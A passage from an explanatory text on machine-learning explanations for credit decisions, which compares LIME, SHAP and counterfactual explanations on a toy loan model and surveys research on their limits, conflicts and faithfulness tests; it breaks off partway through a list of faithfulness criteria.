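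With the all-clear profile as the comparison, the four facts can be added in 24 orders. The delinquency adds 3 points in every order, and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history adds 4 points in the 12 orders where it comes after high utilisation and nothing in the other 12, so it averages 2 points. High utilisation also averages 2, because it adds 4 points only when it comes after the short history. The four Shapley values add up to 9.5, the full gap between −6 and 3.5.

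Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, this is the only way of sharing out the score that has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares and the comparison score add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a fact that is absent from the simplified description of the case gets no share.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

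They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the analyst replaces the distance weights with a specific set. With four facts, profiles with one or three of the applicant's facts get a weight of 1/4, and those with two get 1/8. The profiles with none or all four get infinite weight, which forces the fit through both. The analyst no longer has to choose σ.

At its widest setting, LIME gave coefficients of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley values, but only because no more than two facts interact in this model. If a penalty applied only when three facts were present together, LIME at that setting would assign a quarter of the penalty to each fact and leave a quarter unaccounted for. The Shapley method would assign a third to each.

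For linear models with independent inputs, SHAP gives input j a share of exactly wⱼ·(xⱼ − average of xⱼ). Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note a similar guarantee for additive models, where the share reflects the input's own function gⱼ. These shares are relative to a comparison. If half of all applicants have a delinquency and the comparison is with the average applicant, a delinquency with a weight of 3 points gets a share of 1.5 points.

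### The choice of reference profile

The uniqueness proof does not specify which comparison case to use, and the explanation depends heavily on that choice. The table shows explanations of the same refusal using four different reference profiles, all of which the bank would have lent to.

| Adverse facts in the reference profile | Its score | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
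| None | −6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Short history | −6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Short history, high utilisation | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A fact that the applicant shares with the reference profile always gets an attribution of zero. Depending on the profile, utilisation and the delinquency each range from first place to zero. Someone who picks the reference profile after seeing the applicant's file can therefore keep any single fact off the list.

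An obvious choice, such as setting all inputs to zero, is no more neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows this with a model that uses height, weight and gender. A height or weight of zero makes no sense, and what zero means for gender depends on how the variable is coded.

Another option is to compare the applicant with many reference profiles. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the usual version of SHAP gives the same result as computing the values against each reference case and averaging them. Suppose again that each fact holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others. The average score is then −2.25, and the applicant's shares are 1.5 each for history, utilisation and delinquency and 1.25 for inquiries. No profile in the loan model scores −2.25. Kumar and colleagues raise this as a general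 objection, because people want explanations that contrast an outcome with what they expected, and no one may ever have received or expected the average score.

I

n credit, the choice should follow from the question. "Why was I refused when others got a loan?" calls for approved applicants as the reference, while "Why is my risk above average?" calls for everyone. That narrows the options without settling them, as the table shows.

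The analyst also has to choose whether to divide the score or the decision. The bank refuses an applicant who has a short history, high utilisation and at least one of the other two facts, delinquency and inquiries. If we divide the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, history and utilisation each get 5/12 against the all-clear profile, and delinquency and inquiries each get 1/12. Delinquency has the largest share of the score but ties for the smallest share of the decision. Both calculations are correct, but only the second takes account of the bank's cutoff for refusal.

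### Taking out one input when others depend on it

With a population as the reference, v(S) is an average over the facts outside S, and there are two ways to take it:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The applicant's known facts stay fixed, and the rest come from other applicants' files, whether or not they fit together.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only applicants who share the known facts.

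The marginal and conditional averages are the same when inputs are independent. When inputs are dependent, the choice between them is the dilemma from the previous section, because the marginal average can test the model on impossible applicants and the conditional average can give credit to inputs the model ignores. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average but simplify the calculation by assuming independence, which yields the marginal average. *shapr* argues that this gives misleading results when inputs depend strongly on one another, and its software estimates the conditional average.

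The conditional version can assign importance to an entry that the bank's formula ignores. Suppose we add a fifth entry to the loan file, a debt collector's notice that appears in exactly the files that record a delinquency and that the formula ignores. The marginal calculation still assigns 1.5 to the delinquency and assigns zero to the notice. The conditional calculation assigns 0.75 to each, because learning about one reveals the other. The delinquency drops from joint first place to below the inquiries, even though the bank's formula is unchanged.

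Kumar and colleagues point out that in a discrimination audit, if a protected characteristic and a harmless-looking input always occur together, the characteristic's share depends on whether the auditor lists both or only one. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. This is a serious drawback for files with many entries, because few other applicants share any given combination of facts.

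Neither version is as local as it looks. Amoukou and Brunel study models that switch between formulas. For example, a lender might score existing customers on their account balance and new customers on their length of employment. An existing customer's SHAP values can still include a share for employment, because some of the averaged cases are ones in which the model scores the customer as new. LIME has the same defect. An existing customer who read "your length of employment counted against you" would be misled about how the lender reached their score, even though employment is arguably a genuine part of the contrast with a comparison group that includes new customers.

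### Are the shares a measure of importance?

Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley values even when all the inputs are independent. If a model multiplies d such inputs, each with an average of zero, every input gets a Shapley value of f(x)/d, whatever its own value. They consider this uninformative. The loan model offers a more direct test.

In the loan model, history and utilisation affect the score only in combination, so splitting their effect equally is a reasonable convention, and no other split is better justified. But an applicant can misread the 2-point share as the effect of clearing the short history, when clearing it always changes the score by either 4 points or nothing.

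A second example, from Kumar and colleagues, uses the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where the input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the input gets a Shapley value of +2. A person who sees a positive value for an above-average input may well try to raise that input further, but x = 1 is already optimal and any change lowers the score. A defender can correctly reply that a Shapley value is meant to describe a contrast with the average, not a direction for change, but this means that it cannot on its own tell an applicant what to do.

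Their third objection is mathematical. The classical proof that Shapley values are unique relies on an additivity axiom, which requires the shares for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the shares for each game. Kumar and colleagues see little reason to demand this of a non-additive model. Lundberg and Lee's proof uses consistency instead, building on a 1985 result by Young, and *The many Shapley values* derives separate axioms for the version with a single reference profile. These results show that the method is coherent, but not that the shares are useful to the person who gets them, which is the larger part of the complaint.

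A more practical answer is to report joint effects separately. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) mentions variants of SHAP that do this. For the loan model and the all-clear profile, such a report could read "history and utilisation together 4, delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5", which matches the bank's rule. But with dozens of inputs, the list of possible joint effects soon becomes too long to read.

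### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with a different decision

Counterfactual explanations leave the shares aside. Wachter and colleagues treat finding one as an optimisation problem. For a file x and a desired output y′, they look for a new file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the original file. The program solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, which the provider can offer as alternatives.

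The distance d determines what counts as near. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much that input typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes dollars and years comparable. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, favours solutions that change only a few inputs.

They show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. They searched the same network twice for changes that would raise this student's prediction to the average. The search with plain squared distances produced a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. The search with the recommended distance left the grade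 average unchanged and produced an exam score of 34.9.

For some black students in the data, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

The recommended distance doesn't work for the loan model because it divides by the median absolute deviation of each yes-or-no fact, which is zero unless exactly half of all applicants have that fact. The simplest substitute is to count changed facts. By that count, a longer history and lower utilisation are tied as the nearest of the three changes that would reverse the refusal. The third, clearing both the delinquency and the inquiries, is still minimal in the sense that clearing only one would not reverse the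 refusal.

A counterfactual explanation guarantees that the decision will change if exactly the named facts change and the model stays the same. But it leaves out how the model produced the score and every other change that would lead to a loan.

### Which change to name

The counterfactuals for history and utilisation require the same number of changes, so that count cannot decide between them. Utilisation is more useful as advice because the applicant can lower it by paying off part of a card balance, while a longer history only comes with time. The delinquency, if it happened, cannot be undone.

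Clearing both the delinquency and the inquiries gives the applicant more protection if the bank tightens its limit. If the bank lowered the limit to −1, as in the previous section, an applicant who had followed the advice about utilisation would be refused again at −0.5, while one who had cleared the other two facts would still get the loan at −2. The nearest counterfactual is close to the limit by design, so a small change in the limit can mean that following it no longer gets the applicant the loan.

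*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind this kind of advice. The first is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. The paper's example is a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant told to "earn more" may take a better-paid job, which resets the length of employment and can lead to another refusal. An applicant who waits for a raise improves both inputs, and may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. If the explanation omits length of employment, the applicant has no way to know that changing jobs is risky.

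They also question whether the spread of the training data can put different inputs on a common scale. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. How hard a change is to make varies from person to person, and the data doesn't record it. The third assumption is that the advice can ignore the rest of the applicant's life, which is also missing from the data. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance will not stay in their current one to improve a credit score.

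The last assumption is that the model is stable, gives only a yes or a no, and moves in only one direction as an input rises. Lenders retrain their models regularly. They also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, and the change that earns a high-interest loan may differ from the one that earns a low-interest loan. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, an applicant who overshoots the target is refused again. Wachter and colleagues want lenders to honour a counterfactual as a promise even if the model has changed. This would deal with retraining, but not with side effects or overshooting.

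Günther and colleagues (2026) propose printing the conditions next to the advice. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this will work as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result. Printing the conditions is useful because few applicants would guess the one about the checking account.

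Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which lets applicants choose the one that suits them. Barocas and colleagues reply that a lender that offers too many reveals its model. In the loan example, anyone who knows all three minimal changes, and assumes that an adverse fact never helps, can work out exactly whom the bank refuses. A lender that wants to protect its model will therefore offer fewer, and it can choose the ones that serve its own interests. Barocas and colleagues also worry that a search for easy changes can hide a decision that depended mainly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race.

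*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactual explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons, and concludes that nearly all existing methods produce only one type of sufficient reason. An applicant might also want to know which facts are necessary for any refusal. In the loan model, these are a short history and high utilisation, because the bank refuses only applicants who have both.

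### Three answers for one applicant

| Method | Setting | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Facts that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Default width | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| LIME | Narrow, σ² = 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | History, utilisation |
| Shapley values | Score, against all-clear | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Shapley values | Decision, against all-clear | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 | History, utilisation |
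| Counterfactual | Fewest changes | Change this | Or this | – | – | History or utilisation |

Every entry in the table is correct. The rows differ because they are answers to different questions about the same rule, not because of sampling error or a badly trained model. A letter to the applicant would normally name either a past delinquency or high card utilisation as the main reason for the refusal, without stating which question that answers.

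The difference matters if, for example, the delinquency is a clerical error. A letter based on Shapley values for the score would list it first, so the applicant would know what to dispute, but correcting the record would not be enough to get the loan. A letter based on the nearest counterfactual would tell the applicant how to get the loan, but the false record would stay in the file.

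## What mathematics shows about explaining complex functions

The loan applicant could receive several correct explanations and still not know how the bank would treat anyone else, or the same applicant a year later. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (also circulated as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*) by asking whether an explanation narrows down the functions that the model could be. They prove that explanations from several popular methods do not narrow them down when the model could be a very complex function.

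### Measuring what an explanation rules out

The definition starts from a class F, which contains every function the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank bases its decision to lend or refuse on four yes-or-no facts. There are 16 possible profiles with two possible decisions each, so F contains 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. The refusal eliminates the half under which this applicant would have received the loan, and the remaining 32,768 rules form the set F_predict. If the bank adds that low card utilisation would have secured the loan, the applicant can also eliminate every rule under which the same profile with low utilisation would be refused. The 16,384 rules that agree with both the decision and the explanation form the set F_explain.

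An explanation is trivial if it rules out no function. Repeating the score, for example, is perfectly faithful but adds nothing. A plausible reason is also trivial if the bank would have given it whatever its model was.

Counting fails when an input such as income can take any value, because F is then infinite and usually stays infinite after the explanation. Günther and colleagues therefore use Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. Draw n cases at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class that best matches these meaningless labels. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

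R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the label of case xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labels has complexity 1. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because it cannot adapt to the labels. An explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) is smaller than R_n(F_predict).

We can calculate the complexity in the loan example for n = 1 by counting a refusal as +1 and a loan as −1, and assuming that all 16 profiles are equally likely. Before the counterfactual, the remaining rules can match either label on every profile except the applicant's own, so the complexity is 15/16. The counterfactual fixes the label of one more profile and lowers the complexity to 14/16, so it is only slightly informative.

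If the applicant also knows that an adverse fact never helps, only 168 of the 65,536 rules are possible, and 167 of those refuse the applicant. The same counterfactual now settles eight profiles instead of one, because if low utilisation is enough for someone with the other three adverse facts, it is also enough for anyone with fewer. Only 19 rules remain, and the complexity falls from 15/16 to 7/16. The explanation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the applicant knew beforehand.

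### Why a gradient can leave everything else open

If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the score and the gradient at one point determine the whole function. If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is uninformative. The proof shows that F_explain can match any labels that F_predict can match:

1. Draw the test cases and their random labels. Take any function g that gives the applicant the correct score, even if its gradient there is wrong.
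2. Draw a ball around the applicant's file that is small enough to contain none of the test cases. With continuous inputs, this is possible with probability 1.
3. Build a new function that equals the real model f near the centre of the ball and equals g everywhere outside it, with a smooth transition in between.
4. The new function has the correct score and gradient for the applicant, and it gives every test case the same output as g. It therefore belongs to F_explain and matches the labels exactly as well as g does.

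The gradient rules out every function with a different slope at the applicant's file, but each of those functions has a near-copy that it does not rule out. Seeing the bank's training data would not help the recipient, because the ball in which the two functions differ can be chosen to exclude those cases too.

A gradient explanation can also fail for a model that is simple overall. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay within a tiny distance of a straight line but may wiggle steeply around it. The slope at one point is then the slope of a wiggle, which can't be used to infer the slope of the line.

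Gradients are informative only if the recipient knows a limit on the slopes and on how fast they change. With a limit on the slopes alone, the function could still turn sharply very near the applicant's data. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, extending the known slope over a distance r gives an error of at most βr²/2. Suppose the risk score falls by 0.1 for each extra 1,000 euros of income, and this slope can change by at most 0.02 per 1,000 euros. Then an extra 5,000 euros lowers the score by between 0.25 and 0.75, but an extra 10,000 euros lowers it by anything from 0 to 2.

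### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues concede that the result for gradients is somewhat obvious in hindsight, since a gradient depends only on an arbitrarily small region. SHAP is a harder case because it averages the model's output over a whole population. However, the d SHAP values give only d equations in 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages, which for the loan model means four equations in 15 unknowns.

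The negative result for SHAP concerns decision trees, which split the inputs at cut-offs and assign one output to each resulting box. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for files that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. When inputs are continuous, almost no other file does. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each test case in its own tiny box and assign it any label without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

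The result holds even for additive models built from such trees, where SHAP correctly computes each input's own contribution. Knowing the contribution of an income of 30,000 euros doesn't limit what it could be at 30,500 euros if the function can jump anywhere in between.

An anchor is a rule for which most matching cases get the same decision as the person concerned. Its coverage is the share of all cases that match it, and its precision is the share of matching cases that get that decision. In the loan model, with all profiles equally likely, the rule "short history, high utilisation and a past delinquency" has a coverage of 12.5% and a precision of 100%. Dropping the delinquency condition raises the coverage to 25% but lowers the precision to 75%, because the bank lends to people in this larger group who have neither a delinquency nor many inquiries.

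An anchor is informative for decision trees of unlimited depth if and only if it is perfect. A perfect anchor gives the decision for every input in a region, whereas the exceptions to an imperfect one can be anywhere in the region.

If a counterfactual is provably the nearest case with a different decision, it is informative, because every closer case must get the same decision as the applicant. But the search programs used in practice look for a nearby case without proving that none is nearer. For complex functions, such a counterfactual reveals only the decision at a single point.

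A single point can be enough to establish the decision for nearby profiles if the model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its score changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance. If L is 0.1 per 1,000 euros and the counterfactual profile clears the bank's cut-off by 0.5, every profile within 5,000 euros of it must also get the loan. This works only if the bank reports the score, because a profile that gets the loan might be right at the cut-off.

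| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with bounded gradients and curvature |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision 100% | – | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, not proved nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a Lipschitz function if the score is reported |
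| Counterfactual, proved nearest | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The provider can also add information to the explanation instead of simplifying the model. If the provider guarantees that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant, the gradient becomes informative for any differentiable function with bounded slopes.

### Attributions and the effect of a change

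An applicant may want to know only whether raising one input would raise or lower the score, not how the whole model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the best-known attribution methods cannot guarantee an answer even to this narrower question.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight path from a reference profile to the case.

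Even for a model with one input, a complete attribution method may not show how changing the input affects the output. Suppose x is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1 and the case to explain is x = 0. The functions f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all output 0 there and average 0 overall, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 0. But increasing x raises the first function's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. Conversely, changing a function only far from 0 can change its average, and therefore the attribution, without changing its behaviour near 0.

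Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens generally. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model in the class has both. They treat the recipient as someone testing a hypothesis, for example that the score rises with income against the alternative that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any test based only on the attribution,

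specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already achieves 1. The same limit applies to asking whether the model responds to an input at all, which is what someone looking for a spurious feature needs to know.

The theorem requires inputs that are continuous, or at least take many values, and some reference cases outside the neighbourhood. The class of models must also be rich enough to include ones that behave as specified near the case and continue in a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which answers the question reliably if the change is small enough.

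People do draw the conclusions that the theorem undermines. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measure of patient survival, though this does not follow from the values alone.

### How far the theorems reach

These results concern what a recipient can conclude from an explanation when the model could be any function in a large class, but a trained model is not an arbitrary member of that class. Learning algorithms may favour smoother functions, and a bank has no obvious reason to use a model that reverses direction between incomes of 30,000 and 30,500 euros. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out help from the training data or the learning algorithm.

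They tested this on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and examined 20 cases, shifting one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. Even on these trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on almost every task. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images. LIME's better results suggest that SHAP did poorly partly because the tests concerned small changes near the case, whereas SHAP describes how the case differs from the average one.

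Calling an explanation "uninformative" also claims less in the theorems than in ordinary speech. An anchor with 99% precision counts as uninformative for deep trees, even though a random person who fits the rule has a 99% chance of the same decision. SHAP values and the score together reveal the model's exact average output, but this doesn't count as informative either. Rademacher complexity measures which labels the remaining functions could still match, without considering how probable each function is.

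The opposite problem arises with yes-or-no facts, where an explanation can count as informative while revealing very little. The main theorems of Günther and colleagues assume continuous inputs, so any single profile has probability zero. In the loan model, each profile has probability 1/16, which is why the counterfactual was informative. With 20 yes-or-no facts, a counterfactual would still be informative by their definition, but it would settle only one more profile out of about a million. Günther and colleagues recognise that their definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, and leave this to future work.

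They also consider the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They reply that all the practical methods probe the model on other cases, so the result depends on how the model behaves there. This is a good reply for attributions, but it is weaker for a counterfactual that the bank has promised to honour, because an applicant who makes exactly the named change gets the loan however the model behaves on other cases.

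The limits no longer apply in the same way if the recipient can query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that testing random changes to an input directly can reveal whether the output responds to it, provided the output cannot change too fast. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and the tester wants to know whether shifting an input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five queries detect such a response to one input with more than 90% probability and no false alarms. Testing ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A regulator with access to the model could run such a test, but an applicant with only a letter could not.

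Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are hard to justify for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. The theorems support this conclusion for anyone who wants to infer the model's general behaviour from the explanations alone. The researchers argue that collecting more explanations would not help if each is uninformative.

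### Explanation cards

In June 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards, the source of the savings advice in the previous section, as a remedy. To make a card, the provider uses its access to the model to work out where an explanation holds.

The cards address the problems of overshooting and side effects described in the previous section. For example, in a random forest that Günther and colleagues trained to predict income from census data, working more hours than the counterfactual recommended turned a favourable prediction back into an unfavourable one. Applicants may also assume that people like them would get similar advice, which may not be true.

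A card can include a guarantee that the favourable decision holds throughout a region around the counterfactual, or that the same change would lead to a favourable decision for everyone in a region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that either guarantee makes the counterfactual informative even if the model could be any continuous function. A guarantee that more of one input never hurts is not enough on its own, because it covers only a line of profiles, which has probability zero.

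Their loan card also includes the second kind of region, applying the same advice to applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. A similar card for income prediction recommends a master's degree and working 32 hours a week, but guarantees the result only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's, so a doctorate might undo the benefit.

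Both cards explain single decision trees, where the provider can read the regions directly from the cut-offs. Such regions are harder to find in a large forest or a neural network, so cards for those models are harder to produce. Cards would be most valuable for those models, though, because a bank that uses a single small tree could also publish the tree's rules.

The diagnosis card is for a doctor who wants to know why a model predicts heart disease. It shows a 43-year-old patient with a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and older patients tend to have higher SHAP values for age. The doctor might conclude that the model would assign this patient a higher risk at 53. But the SHAP values of the other inputs can also change with age, and in one of the examples the predicted risk fell as age rose, even though the SHAP values for age suggested it would rise.

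To detect this, the card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients in the data. The provider varies each patient's age within the group's range, records how the prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as a band. The doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age only if the band is narrow. However, the group can be broad, and in the published card it includes men aged 29 to 62.

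The mathematical guarantees for SHAP are weaker than they may sound. SHAP values become informative if the provider guarantees a limit on how much each value varies within a region and these limits add up to less than f(x₀) or less than 1 − f(x₀), where f(x₀) is a predicted probability. For the loan applicant with a default probability of 97%, limits totalling 0.9 would meet this condition, but they would allow similar applicants to have a default probability anywhere from 7% to 100%.

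A second theorem links the SHAP plots to additive models. Suppose that, among cases with the same value of an input, that input's SHAP value has an average variance of at most ε. If this holds for all d inputs, an additive model approximates the real one in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten inputs and a typical variation of 0.05 in each SHAP value, the typical error is at most 0.5. The actual error may be much smaller, and the provider can measure it.

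Günther and colleagues propose user studies to test whether cards reduce misreadings, but have not yet run them. A card also moves the burden of interpretation from the applicant to the provider, which helps only if the provider is honest. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an outside auditor, or a group of users, who pool decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. Small regions make checking difficult. If a guarantee covers one applicant in 10,000, an auditor who collects 10,000 real files can expect only about one that tests it. If the bank or the law allows the auditor to submit invented files, the auditor can place as many as needed inside the region.

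## Conflicting explanations of one decision, and how they are tested

Studies of real data find that conflicting explanations, like those the refused loan applicant could receive, are common. Explanations conflict between methods applied to the same model, and between models that make the same decisions. Researchers have devised tests of faithfulness to decide which explanation to believe, but these tests can also conflict.

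### Different methods, one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value measure different things. They worried when the methods differed on the top inputs, their order or their signs. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing.

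Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that explanations A and B have in common:

FeatureAgreement(A, B, k) = |top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B)| / k.

Rank agreement also requires the shared inputs to be in the same positions. Rank correlation compares the whole orderings and ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The refused applicant's LIME explanations at the default and narrow widths have a feature agreement of 0 for the top two reasons and a rank correlation of −0.78.

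They then applied LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs, and even more on news text. On images, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole segments of the picture, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. How much the methods disagree therefore depends partly on how the analyst divides up the input.

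Disagreement would do little harm if people knew what each method measures. In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements. The study used pairs picked to show various levels of agreement, so it is evidence of how people handle conflicts but not of how often they meet them.

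One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to add agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods conflict. But agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Shapley values and LIME at its widest setting agree exactly on the loan model, yet neither shows the interaction.

### Different models, the same decisions

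Explanations can also conflict when the method stays fixed and the model changes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets: four built from decision trees and one logistic regression, which is a linear model. Thackshanaramana then compared the models' SHAP rankings of the inputs in pairs, using only the cases where all five models predicted the same label, about 68% on average. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons and below 0.3 in 18%. More than three quarters of the pairs differed in at least one of the top three inputs.

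The tree models' explanations agreed with one another much more closely (an average correlation of 0.68) than with the logistic regression's (0.42). On COMPAS data, for example, the main reason for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions in a tree model but age in the logistic regression. On census data, the tree model's top inputs were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. Someone auditing for sex discrimination might therefore investigate the logistic regression and pass the tree model, although both gave the same predictions for the people in the comparison.

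Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent and linear models cannot. But part of the gap may come from how it was measured. The study used different algorithms to compute SHAP values for the trees and the logistic regression. When it repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Another experiment compared tree models trained from different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1, which suggests that the seed had no effect on training and each model was compared with an identical one. The models were also not interchangeable, since their average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83% and they disagreed about nearly a third of the cases.

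Suppose the bank in the loan example switches to the rival formula described earlier, which counts history and utilisation separately at 4 points each. Measured against the all-clear profile, the refused applicant's Shapley values for history and utilisation rise from 2 to 4 each, while delinquency stays at 3 and inquiries at 2.5. The top two reasons change from delinquency and inquiries to history and utilisation, although no applicant gets a different decision. Both explanations are as faithful as Shapley values can be, since each describes the formula it was computed from.

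### Why many models fit equally well

Researchers call the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime:

R_ε = {M : L(M) ≤ L(M*) + ε}.

Here L(M) is the model's average error, M* is the best model in the class, and ε is the loss of performance that the developer will accept.

This set is often large because data only constrain a model for the kinds of people they include. A thousand loan files with 20 inputs each leave out most combinations of inputs, and models can treat those combinations differently without losing any accuracy. When inputs such as income and rent are correlated, a model can also rely on either one or a mixture of the two and make nearly the same predictions. Small differences in measured performance may also be due to chance. On a test set of 200 files, an accuracy of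 80% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so a developer often cannot tell which of two similar models is better.

Explanation methods expose these differences because they query the model on altered records, many of which don't resemble any real person's. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for patients on whom they agreed. Counterfactual explanations are no more stable. For a typical applicant in the German credit data, fewer than half of the changes that reversed a tree-based model's decision also reversed a logistic regression's.

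A developer can measure how much an explanation changes between models. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between the explanations that several models give for one case. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. A lender could compute this score before choosing a model and send cases with low scores to a human. But a high score only shows that another model would probably give a similar explanation, not that the explanation is faithful to the model in use.

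### Three tests of faithfulness

To test an explanation against the model it describes, researchers change the inputs named in the explanation, or those left out, and observe the output. Shanklin and colleagues compare three widely used criteria. In the formulas, s is a score that rises with support for the decision, x is the applicant's file, φ is a list of attributions and R is a set of named reasons.

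- Infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²], where I is a random change to the file. The attributions predict a change of φ·I in the score, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. Lower is better.
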